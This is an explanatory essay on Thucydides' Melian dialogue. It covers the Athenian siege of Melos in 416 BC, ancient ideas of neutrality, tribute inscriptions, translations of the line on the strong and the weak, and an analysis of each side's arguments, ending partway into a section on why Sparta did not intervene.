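# The Melian dialogue and the fate of neutrals between rival great powers

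## What happened at Melos in 416 BC, and was the island neutral?

Melos is a small island in the Aegean Sea, about 110 km east of the Greek mainland. In the summer of 416 BC an Athenian force landed there and told the inhabitants to join Athens's alliance and pay tribute. They refused, held out behind their walls until winter, and then surrendered. The Athenians killed the men they had captured, sold the women and children into slavery, and later sent 500 settlers of their own to take over the land.

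Greek cities did similar things to one another several times in those years. People still discuss Melos because of *The Melian-Athenian Dialogue*, a passage in Thucydides' history of the war. Just before the siege, Thucydides places a long exchange between the Athenian envoys and the island's rulers, in which the Athenians set justice aside and talk about power. The passage later became a founding text of political realism, the view that states act mainly from power and interest because no higher authority enforces rules.

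### Two alliances and a bad peace

The Peloponnesian War (431–404 BC) set Athens against Sparta. Each was a hegemon, a state that leads or dominates a group of others. Sparta, an oligarchy and the strongest land power in Greece, led the Peloponnesian League, made up mostly of mainland cities. Athens, a democracy with a large navy, led an alliance of islands and coastal towns around the Aegean.

That alliance had started out more equal. *Two Inscribed Documents of the Athenian Empire* (Lambert 2017) retells its history from Thucydides. Greek states formed it on the island of Delos in 478, after the defeat of the Persian invasion, to carry the war to the Persians, and it is now known as the Delian League. Members could either send ships or pay a yearly tribute, which the Athenians counted in talents of about 26 kg of silver. More and more of them chose to pay, to avoid campaigns far from home,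 and Athens spent the money on its own fleet. A member that later tried to leave therefore had few ships and little practice in war, and faced a navy it had helped to fund. Naxos tried first, and Athens forced it back in. By about 450 the Athenians had moved the treasury from Delos to their own acropolis and stopped fighting Persia, but they kept collecting tribute. Historians call the result the Athenian empire. When the war with Sparta began, the Athenian leader Pericles told the citizens that their financial advantage depended on the tribute and that they had to keep the allies firmly under control.

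Melos and Thera were the only islands in the Cyclades that had stayed out of the Athenian alliance, as Charles Foster Smith notes in his edition of Thucydides, *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919). Both traced their origins to Spartan colonists. This kinship gave them a reason to keep away from Athens, but Athenian ships controlled the sea between them and Sparta.

The Peace of Nicias ended ten years of fighting between Athens and Sparta in 421, but the rivalry continued. Athenian troops fought against the Spartans at Mantinea in 418, on the side of Sparta's enemy Argos, and the treaty nominally survived. Thucydides reports that in the same summer as the landing on Melos, the Athenian commander Alcibiades sailed to Argos and carried off 300 citizens whom he suspected of favouring Sparta, while an Athenian garrison at Pylos, on the Spartans' own coast, took a great deal of plunder. The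 Spartans still did not renounce the treaty, but they responded by announcing that any of their people who wished to raid the Athenians could do so.

### Thucydides as a witness

Thucydides had been an Athenian general in this war. He arrived too late to save the city of Amphipolis from a Spartan force in 424, and Athens exiled him for it. He was still in exile in 416, so he did not attend the talks at Melos, and he does not name anyone who described them to him. Scholars cite his work by book and chapter, so 5.89 means book 5, chapter 89. The Melian episode fills 5.84–116.

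Historians have long asked how much of the dialogue was actually spoken. Bosworth, in *Athens and Melos*, says it is clearly not a verbatim report, but sees no reason to doubt that the Athenian generals put a case to the Melian government and that Thucydides gives the substance of what he believed they said. Historians generally accept the narrative before and after the dialogue as it stands, since thousands of soldiers could have told Thucydides how many ships sailed, who commanded them and in which season the city fell.

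### From the raid of 426 to the surrender

Athens first used force on Melos in the summer of 426, during the open war with Sparta. The general Nicias arrived with sixty ships and 2,000 hoplites, the heavily armed infantry of the Greek cities. According to Thucydides (3.91), the Melians, although islanders, would not be subject to Athens or even join its alliance, and the Athenians wished to bring them over. The troops laid waste the farmland, but the Melians did not give in, and the fleet sailed on to Oropus on the mainland, where the hoplites landed and set off for Tanagra (*History of the Peloponnesian War*, trans. Richard Crawley, 1914). In 425/4 (the Athenian year ran from summer to summer), Athens put Melos on its list of tribute-payers. The Melians paid nothing, and Athens took no further action for some eight years.

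The force that Athens sent to Melos in 416 BC was meant to stay. Thirty Athenian ships, six from Chios and two from Lesbos carried about 3,000 soldiers: 1,200 Athenian hoplites, 300 archers, 20 mounted archers and about 1,500 hoplites from the allies and the islands. Bosworth puts the entire population of Melos at not much more than 3,000, so the attackers outnumbered the island's men even without counting the rowers.

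Crawley's translation of Thucydides gives 1,600 Athenian hoplites in this passage, but the correct figure is 1,200. The Greek text in Graves's edition of Book 5 reads "two hundred and a thousand", and the notes to the chapter mention no rival reading. Rex Warner, Benjamin Jowett and Smith all translate 1,200. The figure of 1,600 appears earlier in Henry Dale's *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1851), which also has 5,500 allied hoplites where other translators have 1,500. Modern accounts that give the expedition 3,400 men or more have used the mistaken number.

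The Athenian generals, Cleomedes and Tisias, pitched camp and sent envoys before doing any damage. The Melians did not let the envoys address the people, but had them speak before the magistrates and "the few", which Smith takes to be the chief governing body, a chamber of oligarchs. In Thucydides' account, the envoys remark on this at once. The Athenian terms were a tribute-paying alliance, with the Melians keeping the use of their property. The rulers answered that they would not give up in a moment the liberty they had held for 700 years. They offered friendship and a treaty under which Melos would be the enemy of neither side, and asked the Athenians to leave.

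The Athenians instead built a wall around the city, dividing the work among the allied contingents. Most of the army then went home, leaving a garrison to blockade the city by land and sea. Although outnumbered, the Melians twice captured part of the wall. The first time, they attacked at night opposite the market-place, killed some of the guards, and carried in grain and other supplies before withdrawing. In the winter they took another stretch that had few guards. Athens responded by sending reinforcements under Philocrates, who pressed the siege hard. Thucydides writes that there was also "some treachery from inside", and the city surrendered unconditionally.

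Thucydides does not identify the traitors or their motive. Hunger must have played a part, since within two years the comic poet Aristophanes could joke about "Melian starvation" to an Athenian audience. Bosworth adds that some Melians had made overtures to the Athenians before the end, and that a democratic faction may have seen no reason to die for an oligarchy's decision. That would fit the closed meeting at the start, though nobody can prove it.

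Thucydides reports in two sentences that the Athenians put to death the men of military age they had captured and enslaved the women and children. He mentions no debate or decree, but Bosworth assumes that the assembly in Athens made the decision, as it had in 427 BC over Mytilene, a rebel ally on Lesbos. In that case, the Athenians voted to kill every man of military age, then reversed the vote the next day. Some Melians escaped, and a community of them later returned.

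The enslavement was ordinary by the standards of the time. Xenophon, a younger contemporary of Thucydides, calls it a universal law that the people and property of a captured city belong to the victor. But Bosworth thinks killing men who had surrendered violated a general Greek principle as well as common sense, because people gain nothing by surrendering if it does not save their lives. The Athenians had done the same at Scione, in the north, a few years earlier, but Scione was an ally that had revolted, while Melos had never belonged to the alliance.

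### What neutrality meant to Greeks

A neutral is a state that takes neither side in a war between others. Classical Greek had no technical term for one. English versions of 5.84 call the Melians neutral, but the literal Greek is "being of neither" and keeping quiet. Graves remarks that a word is missing, since one would expect "allies of neither". In the talks, the Melians describe the idea more fully as being friends instead of enemies, and allies of neither side.

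Bauslaugh (2023), in *The Concept of Neutrality in Classical Greece*, finds that Greeks respected neutrals from an early date and in almost every war of the Classical period, although they had no purely diplomatic language for neutrality. He connects this respect with a widespread acceptance that warfare needed limits. His evidence includes a peace of 371 BC in which the leading belligerents accepted a clause on neutrality. In the Peloponnesian War itself, most of Achaea, on the north coast of the Peloponnese, began as neutral. So the Melians' request to stay out of the war was not unheard of.

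No court enforced this kind of custom. If no treaty recognised a city's position, "uncommitted" describes the city better than "neutral", and its safety depended on the restraint of whichever hegemon could reach it. A state that broke the custom would lose some of the other Greeks' good opinion, and would have to judge for itself how much that mattered.

Thucydides says that the Melians at first kept quiet and took neither side. Then, when the Athenians tried to compel them by ravaging their land, they "went to war openly", in Smith's translation. Read strictly, this means that Melos was no longer neutral in 416, because it had been in a state of war with Athens since the raid and no source mentions a treaty ending it. Yet neither Thucydides nor any other writer of the period records a hostile act by the Melians in the ten years between the raid and 416.

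Two details in the Greek of the dialogue also bear on Melos's neutrality. The Athenian envoys say they will not bother to claim that they are attacking because Melos has wronged them. They would hardly have given up a real grievance, or Thucydides would hardly have made them do so. And when the Melians speak of help from a Spartan alliance, the verb in Graves's text is in the future tense (the alliance "will be added" to their strength), whereas Warner's "our alliance with the Spartans" can give the impression that a pact already existed. Taken together, the evidence suggests that Melos was an uncommitted island that Athens had formally made an enemy, and that it then did nothing in response.

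### Two inscriptions

Besides Thucydides, there are two lists carved in stone, one of them Athenian. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decrees about reassessment of tribute of the Delian League, 425/4 BC* translates the measures by which Athens raised its demands during the war. The tribute had "become too little", so the assembly set up assessors and a special court of jurors to fix new amounts, which were not to fall below the old ones unless a city's land could not support them. The Melians are listed fourth among the islands, at 15 talents, roughly 390 kg of silver. Naxos and Andros were assessed at the same amount, and Paros at 30 talents. The editors give payments from the 430s for those three (Naxos under 7 talents, Andros 6, Paros 18) but have no earlier payment to list for Melos or Thera.

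The list is good evidence of what Athens claimed, but it does not show that Melos had agreed. Bosworth points out that Athens assessed many states that year that it did not control. Still, a second decree required every assessed city to bring a cow and a suit of armour to the Great Panathenaia, the main Athenian festival, and to march in the procession. An Athenian official who accepted the list would have regarded Melos as a subject nine years behind on its payments.

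The Spartan stone could be stronger evidence against Melian neutrality. It lists gifts to Sparta's war effort from states and private individuals, including two from "the Melians", one of twenty minas of silver (about 12.5 kg) and one of a sum that is now lost. A state that helps pay for one side's war is not neutral. But the stone is undated, and scholars have placed it anywhere between 479 and 386 BC.

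If the Melians gave the money in 428 or 427, they had broken their neutrality before Nicias sailed, and his raid looks like a reprisal. If they gave it in 426 or 425, the gift would be their response to the raid, and would fit Thucydides' remark that the ravaging turned them into open enemies. If the date is about 409, the donors were refugees from the massacre, and the gift has no bearing on the events of 416.

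Most scholars have preferred an early date. W. T. Loomis, who re-edited the stone in 1992 with a newly found fragment, argued for 427, when the Spartan admiral Alcidas took a fleet across the Aegean. He reasoned partly that after 416 there were no Melian men left to give anything until Sparta restored the survivors in 405. Bleckmann (1993), in *Sparta und seine Freunde im Dekeleischen Krieg* ("Sparta and its friends in the Decelean War", the last phase of the conflict), rejected that premise. Thucydides writes only that the Athenians killed the men they had captured. Bleckmann argues that if as few as fifty had escaped, they would have been "the Melians", just as the people of Aegina remained "the Aeginetans" after Athens drove them from their island. Exiles could have borrowed the small sum of twenty minas or drawn it from deposits in a temple such as Delphi.

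His better evidence comes from the other donors. Ephesus, on the coast of Asia Minor, gave a thousand Persian gold coins, worth more than 4.5 talents, and did not leave Athens's alliance until 413/412. On the early date of 427, a tribute-paying subject of Athens was financing Athens's enemy, and the Spartans were publicising this on a slab well over a metre long. Loomis argued that the Ephesians had no defence against Alcidas's fleet and hoped to be rid of Athenian rule for less than a year's tribute. This is possible, but Alcidas did nothing for the cities of that coast, and it is hard to see why Sparta would have wanted a monument to them. The list also includes a group of exiles from Chios. Historians know of pro-Spartan Chian exiles whom a Spartan admiral took home in 409/408, but they have to assume that such a group existed in 427. Bleckmann dates the inscription to about 409 but concedes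 that he cannot prove it.

Bosworth likewise thinks the stone probably dates from much later than the raid. The late date seems more likely, chiefly because of Ephesus. Even if the gift was made in 427, it would explain only the raid of the following year, which Thucydides attributes to Melos's refusal to join. The stone is therefore not enough to show that Melos provoked its own destruction.

### Why Athens wanted the island

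The Athenian envoys explain their motives at length in the talks. Historians have proposed further motives that nobody mentions there, and some fit the facts better than others.

The expedition made little sense as a way of raising money, although the land that went to the 500 settlers was worth having. The 15 talents of Melian tribute would have been about one per cent of the at least 1,460 talents that Athens assessed in 425/4. A warship's crew cost about a talent a month, so thirty Athenian ships with full crews would have used up two years of that tribute in a month.

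Melos's earlier defiance is a more plausible reason for the attack. The island had refused to submit when Athens attacked it in 426 and had then ignored its tribute assessment. Athens depended on tribute and could not be indifferent to such a conspicuous refusal, but the war with Sparta occupied its forces. After the peace of 421, and still more after Mantinea, it had ships and men free. The peace therefore helps to explain why the attack came in 416, but it also removes the best excuse for it. Bosworth observes that in peacetime the Melians' sympathy for Sparta was no threat to Athens, and he concludes that the motive was imperial expansion.

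Melos's harbours also mattered. A trireme, the standard warship, carried some 200 men and had almost no room for stores and nowhere for the crew to sleep. It put in to land practically every day for food, water and rest, and it could not safely ride out bad weather at sea. A day's travel was about 80 km and Asia Minor lay about 300 km from Athens, so a fleet crossed the Aegean from island to island, and whoever held the ports could decide who crossed. Seizing a neutral to keep a rival from using it is the denial motive, and the worry behind it was reasonable here, since a neutral Melos might have let a Spartan fleet in. Bleckmann notes that in the last phase of the war Spartan ships attacked Melos, by then an Athenian possession, on their voyage towards Ionia.

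The wish to keep Melos out of Spartan hands explains the raid of 426 better than the siege. In 426 Athens and Sparta were at war, and Alcidas had taken a Spartan fleet across the Aegean only the summer before. Ten years later Sparta was keeping a treaty and had no fleet in those waters. Many Athenians probably expected the war to resume, and they might still have wanted to secure the island before it did. But in the dialogue the Athenian envoys never mention ports or supplies. They say they are concerned that the cities Athens already ruled would take a free Melos as a sign that Athens was afraid to attack it.

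## What do the Athenians and the Melians argue?

The Athenians explain this concern about their subjects only after settling what the two sides may discuss. The talks fill 5.85 to 5.113, and Thucydides presents them as short alternating speeches. Andrewes, in *The Melian Dialogue and Perikles' Last Speech* (1960), divides them into two overlapping parts. Up to about 5.105, the subject is why Athens needs to end the island's independence. After that, it is mostly whether anyone will rescue the Melians if they refuse to submit.

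### The ground rules

The Athenians begin by guessing that the Melians have kept them from addressing the people for fear that one long, unanswered speech would win the crowd over. They propose to do without long speeches and invite the Melians to interrupt whenever they hear something they dislike (5.85). The Melians do not object to a quiet discussion, but they point out that the Athenians have brought an army and will judge their own case. They expect war if they prove to be in the right and so refuse to submit, and slavery if they lose the argument (5.86).

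The Athenians do not dispute this complaint. Instead, they threaten to break off the talks unless the Melians keep to the facts in front of them and to the question of saving their city (5.87). Bosworth (2009), in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, objects to the word "slavery". He argues that a city that submitted kept its land and continued to exist, so it was enslaved only metaphorically, while resistance could bring literal slavery. The choice of word matters for the rest of the debate because the case for resisting depends on how bad submission would be.

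The Melians ask for some indulgence, since people in their position naturally try every argument, and accept the terms of discussion (5.88). The Athenians then propose that both sides drop all talk of right (5.89). They will not claim that beating the Persians entitles them to an empire, or that Melos has injured them. In return, the Melians should not expect to get anywhere by saying that they stayed out of Sparta's campaigns, although Spartan colonists, or that they have done Athens no harm. The Athenians thereby give up two claims that, by their own account, nobody would believe. The Melians give up two that were, as far as anyone can now tell, true. (One online copy of Warner's Thucydides has lost some words here, and so has the Athenians assert the very injury they decline to assert.)

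Bosworth defends the rule with an argument from Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who translated Thucydides in 1629. The assembly in Athens had almost certainly ordered the generals to take the island. The generals could not go home and report that the order was unjust, and early in the war the Athenians had censured their generals at Potidaea merely for agreeing to a settlement without consulting them. The two sides could only discuss whether Athens would get Melos "by fair or foul means", as Hobbes put it. This is probably a good account of the generals' position, but the envoys never say that they are bound by orders. They say "we" throughout and defend the policy as their own.

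To win under such a rule, according to Bosworth, the Melians needed to prove that Athens would lose nothing and gain something by leaving them independent. Such arguments existed, and an Athenian envoy named Euphemus made one in Sicily soon afterwards, when he told the people of Camarina that Athens's own interest required its Sicilian allies to stay free.

### The sentence about the strong and the weak

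The Athenians support their rule with a general statement. Its second half, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must" in Crawley's 1874 translation, has become the most quoted line in Thucydides. *The Old Order is Not Coming Back*, Mark Carney's speech as Canadian prime minister at Davos in January 2026, quotes it in nearly this form and, like most people, leaves out the first half, which is about justice. Translators differ over both halves.

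| Translator | Justice applies | The strong | The weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes (1629) | "when the necessity is equal" | "exact as much as they can" | "yield to such conditions as they can get" |
| Crawley (1874) | "between equals in power" | "do what they can" | "suffer what they must" |
| Jowett (1881) | "where the pressure of necessity is equal" | "exact what they can" | "grant what they must" |
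| Warner (1954) | given "equality of power to compel" | "do what they have the power to do" | "accept what they have to accept" |
| The Greek, word for word | from the equal compulsion | do (or exact) possible things | yield |

The Greek sets *dikaia*, "just things", against *dunata*, "possible things". The strong do the possible things. The last verb, *xunchorousin*, means to yield, concede or give way, and it has no clear object. Sententiae Antiquae's *The Strong and the Weak* (2025), a classicist's notes on the passage, points out that Hobbes, Jowett and Warner seem to have treated "possible things" as the object of both verbs. The grammar allows this reading, which gives the line the balance that makes it easy to remember.

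The second half of the Greek sentence has no word for "must". Mary Beard complained in The New York Review of Books in 2010 that the popular version is not what Thucydides wrote. She thought that even "have to comply", which she quotes from the commentator Simon Hornblower, overstates the compulsion, since the Greek has only "the weak comply". Neville Morley also omits "must" in The Conversation's *Mark Carney invoked Thucydides at Davos* (2026), writing that the weak "give up" what the strong exact.

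Crawley's "suffer" is partly defensible. The first half of the sentence mentions compulsion, and a reader may fairly carry it over, since the weak presumably yield because of it. In Victorian English, "suffer" could also still mean "allow" or "put up with", which is closer to the Greek than the word now sounds. But Willett (2011) remarks that Crawley tends to simplify, and the result here misleads modern readers, who associate "suffer" with pain and think of the massacre. The Athenians were talking about submission, which people can refuse, and which would have prevented the massacre.

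Crawley also changed the first half. The Greek noun is *ananke*, necessity or compulsion, with no word for power beside it. Hobbes and Jowett kept the sense of necessity. Bosworth reads the Athenians as saying that when two states are under equal pressure to settle a dispute, they settle it by asking what is just, not that justice exists only between states of about equal strength.

In his first example, from 425, the Athenians had trapped a Spartan force on the island of Sphacteria, off the Peloponnese. Sparta badly wanted peace, but Athens felt no need for it and demanded territory it had given up twenty years before. The Spartan envoys broke off the talks. In 421 both cities had strong reasons to stop fighting, and they worked out terms that each could call fair. Athens and Sparta were comparable powers both times, and the difference was how much each needed an agreement. Conversely, when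 Athens and a smaller state such as Corcyra faced the same threat, they had to treat each other as partners despite their unequal power.

If Bosworth is right, justice did not apply to Melos because the Melians had every reason to negotiate and the Athenians had almost none, not simply because Melos was weak. The Melians can therefore try to show that Athens is under some pressure too, as they do in their next argument.

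### Fairness as a common protection

Since they may speak only of advantage, the Melians say that everyone benefits from preserving a "common protection" (5.90), by which people in danger should be able to appeal to what is fair and even gain something by arguments that fall short of strict proof. They say Athens has as much interest in this as anyone, because if Athens ever fell, others would take terrible revenge and make it an example to the world.

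Bosworth treats this as a way round the rule, and compares it with the speech of the Plataeans, who appealed to justice in 427 when they were on trial for their lives before Spartan judges. But it is also an argument from self-interest, as the Athenians had required: a city that shows restraint while it is strong can hope for restraint from others when it is weak. The argument succeeds only if Athens has some real chance of falling, its conquerors would be open to appeals for fairness, and its conduct at Melos would affect their response. The last condition is the hardest to establish. Greek customs of restraint in war depended on example, so a breach by the greatest city in Greece might well have weakened them, but nobody could have said by how much.

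The Athenians answer that they do not fear the end of their empire (5.91). They argue that a ruling power such as Sparta is not cruel to those it defeats, and that subjects who overthrow their masters are far more dangerous. Athens, they say, will take that risk. In Jowett's translation of Thucydides, they say that they are fighting less against the Spartans than against their own subjects.

This answers the Melians' argument only in part. If Sparta spares defeated rivals for its own reasons, Athens does not need to show restraint now to be spared by Sparta later. But Sparta is a poor example, since the Spartans had executed the Plataeans who surrendered to them in 427. The Athenians also admit that their subjects might one day defeat them, and those subjects would remember best how Athens had treated small islands. The Athenians dismiss this point with "Leave that to us" and do not answer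 it.

The Athenians add that they have come for the good of their empire and want to save Melos, for the benefit of both sides. The Melians ask how it can be as good for them to be slaves as for the Athenians to rule (5.92). The Athenians answer that the Melians would escape the worst, and Athens would profit by not destroying them (5.93). This is true if the Melians can only submit or be destroyed. But submission would leave them worse off than they were before the fleet arrived, and the Athenians themselves had removed the option of continuing as before.

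### Neutrality and the look of weakness

The Melians ask whether Athens would accept them as friends instead of enemies, allied with neither side (5.94). The Athenians refuse. Their central argument is that Melian hostility hurts them less than Melian friendship would, because their subjects would see friendship as a sign of Athenian weakness but see hatred as a sign of Athenian power (5.95).

The Melians ask whether Athens's subjects see no difference between a city that has nothing to do with Athens and cities that are mostly Athenian colonies or defeated rebels (5.96). The question is a good one, because Athens could leave a stranger alone without implying that a rebel may go free. The Athenians reply that their subjects think both have a fair enough case in terms of right, but believe that independent cities stay independent because they can defend themselves, and that Athens leaves them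 alone out of fear (5.97). The Athenians argue that conquering Melos would therefore make the empire safer as well as larger, and that this matters more because the Melians are islanders, and weak ones, while Athens claims to rule the sea.

This is the reputation motive, in which a state attacks a weak party so that others will not think the attacker weak. It answers the question if the subjects do reason this way, but the Athenians offer no evidence that they do, and name no city that had grown restless because Melos was free. Athens was not alone in this reasoning, however. Bosworth notes that when the Spartan general Brasidas was trying to win over Athens's northern subjects in 424, he told the first city he came to that a refusal would fatally damage his cause.

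The Athenian argument leaves the Melians with almost nothing to offer, because Athens objects to what others would conclude from their freedom rather than to anything they could stop doing. Friendlier behaviour would only strengthen that conclusion. Athens also created part of the problem by sending a fleet. Few subjects can have thought much about an island that Athens had ignored for years, but everyone would notice if 38 ships landed there and went home with nothing. In Thucydides' account, neither side explores a compromise, such as a token payment that Athens could show its subjects while Melos stayed out of the war.

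Next the Melians appeal to an interest that both sides share. They argue that every neutral state will look at Melos and expect its own turn to come, so Athens will strengthen its existing enemies and create new ones (5.98). The Athenians reply that they have little fear of mainland states, which are secure in their freedom and will be slow to take precautions. They fear islanders outside anyone's control and subjects already bitter at Athenian rule, who are the most likely to act recklessly (5.99).

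Bosworth thinks this reply answers the Melians' warning, because only the weakest Greeks would feel threatened. It does answer it for the mainland, if the Athenians have judged the mainlanders correctly, but it is less convincing for the islands, given the Melians' own quiet record. The Athenians also count resentful subjects as dangerous, so conquest would only move the Melians from one dangerous group to the other. The Athenians needed to show that a bitter subject with a garrison is safer than a quiet neutral, which may be true, but they do not argue it.

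### Honour and hope

The Melians then argue that if the Athenians risk so much to keep their empire, and their subjects risk so much to escape it, people who are still free would be base and cowardly not to try everything before submitting (5.100). The Athenians reply that the Melians have to think about their lives and about not resisting people far stronger than themselves, because this is not a contest between equals, with honour for the winner and shame for the loser (5.101).

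The Melians had asked what a free people ought to do, and the Athenians in effect tell them to ask instead what will keep them alive. The Athenian view had much support in Greek tradition, and Bosworth quotes the poet Hesiod, who called it senseless to match oneself against the stronger. But the Athenians were also famous for having refused to submit to Persia in 480, when the odds looked hopeless. Bosworth rejects the comparison because the Athenians in 480 had the most formidable navy in Greece and a network of allies, were not under siege, and could have migrated or come to terms even after a defeat. He seems right about the odds, but his argument shows only that acting honourably would bring more harm to the weak, not that they have no obligation to do so.

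The Melians then argue that the outcome is uncertain, because fortune in war sometimes evens out a difference in numbers. They would lose all hope at once by yielding, but still have some if they fight (5.102). The Athenians reply that hope is a comfort in danger, and that it harms people with resources to spare but does not destroy them. Those who stake everything on it see it for what it is only when they are ruined, too late to learn from the mistake. The Athenians warn the Melians that they are weak and that "a single turn of the scale" could finish them. They urge them not to imitate people who could still save themselves by ordinary means but turn to prophecies and oracles when their visible hopes fail (5.103).

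The Athenians do not deny that weaker sides sometimes win, but they object to how much the Melians would be staking. The two sides disagree about how much life as a tributary is worth. Suppose a Melian values independence at 1, destruction at 0, and life as a tributary at some number *s* in between. If resistance ends in either independence or destruction, it makes sense only when the chance of success is greater than *s*. Someone who regards tribute as slavery puts *s* near 0, so even a slim chance is enough. The Athenians, who offer to let the Melians keep their land and their lives, put it near 1.

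Melians may have differed over how much they would lose by submitting. Bosworth argues that the oligarchs had a vested interest in independence. If so, the oligarchs who negotiated with Athens were judging submission by what they themselves would lose, while risking the lives of everyone in the city.

### The gods and the Spartans

When the Athenians challenge their hope, the Melians give two reasons for it. They trust the gods to grant them fortune as good as Athens's, because they are just men facing unjust ones. They also expect the Spartans to make up for Melos's lack of strength, because kinship and honour oblige Sparta to help (5.104).

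The Athenians reply that they expect as much favour from the gods as the Melians do (5.105). They say they believe of the gods, and know of men, that "by a necessary law of their nature they rule wherever they can". They add that Athens did not make this law and was not the first to act on it, and that the Melians would do the same with the same power. If the gods themselves rule wherever they can, they have no reason to punish Athens for doing so. But the Athenians say only that they "believe" this of the gods, so they, like the Melians, are relying on belief without evidence.

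Bosworth adds that few Greeks of the time would have disputed the law. Hermocrates, a Syracusan leader and opponent of Athens, likewise says elsewhere in Thucydides that it is human nature to rule those who yield and to resist those who attack. The Melians had already made the second point when they spoke of honour. If human nature excuses conquest, it also excuses resistance, but the Athenians mention only the part that supports their case.

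The Athenians say that the Spartans behave very well among themselves, but in dealing with others are the clearest case known of people who call what they like honourable and what suits them just. The Melians then appeal to Sparta's interest instead of its honour. They argue that because the Spartans follow their interest, they will not betray the Melians, their own colonists, since this would lose them the trust of their friends in Greece and help their enemies (5.106). The Athenians answer that interest goes with safety, while justice and honour bring danger, which the Spartans seldom seek (5.107).

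This reply is sharp, but it ignores what the Melians had just said. A state can have an interest in its good name and may have to take risks to protect it. The Athenians had used the same reasoning themselves when they explained that they were attacking Melos for the sake of their own reputation. A better answer would have been that Sparta's reputation could survive the loss of one small island.

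The Melians reply that the Spartans would more readily face danger for them than for others, because Melos lies near the Peloponnese and common blood makes the Melians reliable (5.108). The Athenians answer that a prospective ally looks for superior power and cares little about the goodwill of those asking for help. They say the Spartans consider power more than most, attacking even their neighbours only with many allies, and are unlikely to cross to an island while Athens controls the sea (5.109). The Melians respond that Sparta might send others, and that the Cretan Sea is wide enough to make slipping through easier than catching those who try. If that failed, they say, Sparta could invade Athens's own territory or stir up the allies whom Brasidas had not reached (5.110).

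The Athenians concede that Sparta might attack elsewhere, but say they have never abandoned a siege out of fear of such an attack (5.111). This is their best answer on the subject because it holds whether or not the Spartans act. Whether the Melians had good reason to expect Spartan help is a separate question, which depends on Sparta's fleet, treaties and habits.

### The offer and the refusal

The Athenians then sum up by saying that the Melians agreed to discuss the safety of their city but have mentioned nothing that a person could rely on to save it. The Melians' strongest points, they say, rest on hope and the future. They warn the Melians against being swayed by the word "disgrace". Many people who feared disgrace have walked into a disaster they could see coming, and it was more disgraceful than what they had feared because it came from folly and not from bad luck. The Athenians see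 no dishonour in giving way to the greatest city in Greece when it offers terms as moderate as a tributary alliance. They say that the people who do best stand up to their equals, defer to their superiors and treat their inferiors with moderation. They remind the Melians that they have one country and that its fate depends on this one decision.

Bosworth thinks the urgency in this speech is real and interprets the whole dialogue in light of it. He argues that the harsh language had a humane purpose, which was to frighten the oligarchs into surrendering and so spare everyone a siege. The envoys may well have wanted this, since a quick surrender suited them too, and their offer was mild compared with what followed. But the people making the offer were also the ones who would carry out the threat, and they never explain why tribute from Melos is worth a war.

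After the Athenians withdraw, the Melians keep to their earlier decision (5.112). They will trust in the fortune the gods have sent them so far and in the help of men, meaning the Spartans. They also repeat their offer of neutrality, although the Athenians have already explained why they cannot accept Melian friendship. The envoys reply that only the Melians think the future more certain than what is before their eyes. They add that the Melians have staked most on the Spartans, luck and hope, and so will be most completely deceived (5.113).

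### Description, justice and advice

People often quote the line about the strong and the weak for several purposes at once. Morley notes that some offer it as a description of the world and others as a rule that the weak should submit. The Athenians make three separate claims in the talks, and a reader can accept any one of them without the others.

The Athenians' descriptive claim is that the strong do what they can and the weak yield, which they strengthen into a law of nature at 5.105. It is false as a universal statement, because the Melians refuse to yield, and can hold only as a claim about what usually happens. The Athenians' closing advice that powerful states should treat their inferiors with moderation also counts against reading it as a necessity, since the advice assumes that these states can do less than their power allows.

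In the first half of the sentence at 5.89, the Athenians make a different claim, that people settle matters by what is just only when both sides are under equal compulsion. This does not follow from the description of how strong states behave. Someone may agree that strong states constantly take what they want and still say that they act unjustly when they do. The claim may be a good account of when states bother to argue about justice but a bad account of what justice is, a question philosophers have disputed at length.

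The advice that the weak should submit does not depend on either of the other claims. A friend of Melos who thought the Athenians were in the wrong might still have urged surrender because the walls would not hold. Accepting that justice was out of reach would not have settled whether to surrender either, since the Melians could still have preferred the risk of death to subjection.

James argues in *Indicting the Athenians* that readers judge the criticism of Melian resistance harshly partly because the Athenians voice it. James compares them to the kidnapper in an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. A family friend could reasonably say, "Children should be with their parents, so you should pay," but the same advice is outrageous from the man holding the child. The Athenians talk as though their attack were a fact of nature and only the Melians had a choice. This is a fault in the speakers,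 but the Melians still had to decide whether the advice was sound.

### The arguments side by side

| Melian argument | Athenian answer | The Melians are right if | The Athenians are right if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness protects everyone, and Athens may need it (5.90) | Sparta spares the defeated, and the other risk is ours (5.91) | Athens could fall, and the victors would remember Melos | The victors would decide for reasons of their own |
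| A friendly neutral does no harm (5.94, 5.96) | Our subjects would think us afraid (5.95, 5.97) | Subjects can tell a neutral from a rebel | Subjects look only at strength, and would act on it |
| Other neutrals will become enemies (5.98) | Mainlanders will wait, and islanders are the danger (5.99) | Alarmed neutrals can do Athens real damage | A conquered Melos is safer than a free one |
| Giving in without a fight is cowardly (5.100) | There is no shame in yielding to the far stronger (5.101) | Freedom is worth risking the city for | Survival comes first |
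| War is uncertain (5.102) | Hope ruins those who stake everything (5.103) | The chance is real, and tribute is almost as bad as ruin | The chance is tiny, and tribute is bearable |
| The gods favour the just (5.104) | The gods also rule where they can (5.105) | The gods reward justice in war | The gods do not punish conquest |
| Honour, kinship and interest will bring Sparta (5.104–110) | Sparta avoids risk, and we do not abandon sieges (5.105–111) | Sparta will come and can break the siege | Sparta stays at home, or its help changes nothing |

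## Why did Sparta not come to the rescue?

Sparta did nothing for Melos during the siege. Thucydides mentions no relief force, no appeal from the island and no debate about it in Sparta, so the Spartans' reasons have to be inferred from what else they were doing at the time. The Melians had counted on kinship, Spartan honour and a short crossing, and the Athenians had answered that the Spartans avoided risk and helped only where they were clearly stronger.

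### Sparta's position in 416

Sparta had no known treaty with Melos, but it had two with Athens. The Peace of Nicias, sworn in 421 for fifty years, forbade each side to attack the other or the other's allies. In a separate alliance that year, each side promised to help the other against invaders, and Athens promised to help Sparta if its slaves revolted. Since Melos was not a Spartan ally, the Athenian landing did not break the peace, but a Spartan attack on the besiegers would have.

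By 416 Athens and Sparta had both badly strained their agreements, and Sparta had several possible pretexts for war. But the Spartans had not gone to war even over the Athenian plundering raids from Pylos that summer, so they were very unlikely to do so over Melos. War with Athens had also been dangerous for them at home. During the earlier fighting, helots, the unfree people who farmed the Spartans' land, had deserted, and the Spartans had feared a general revolt.

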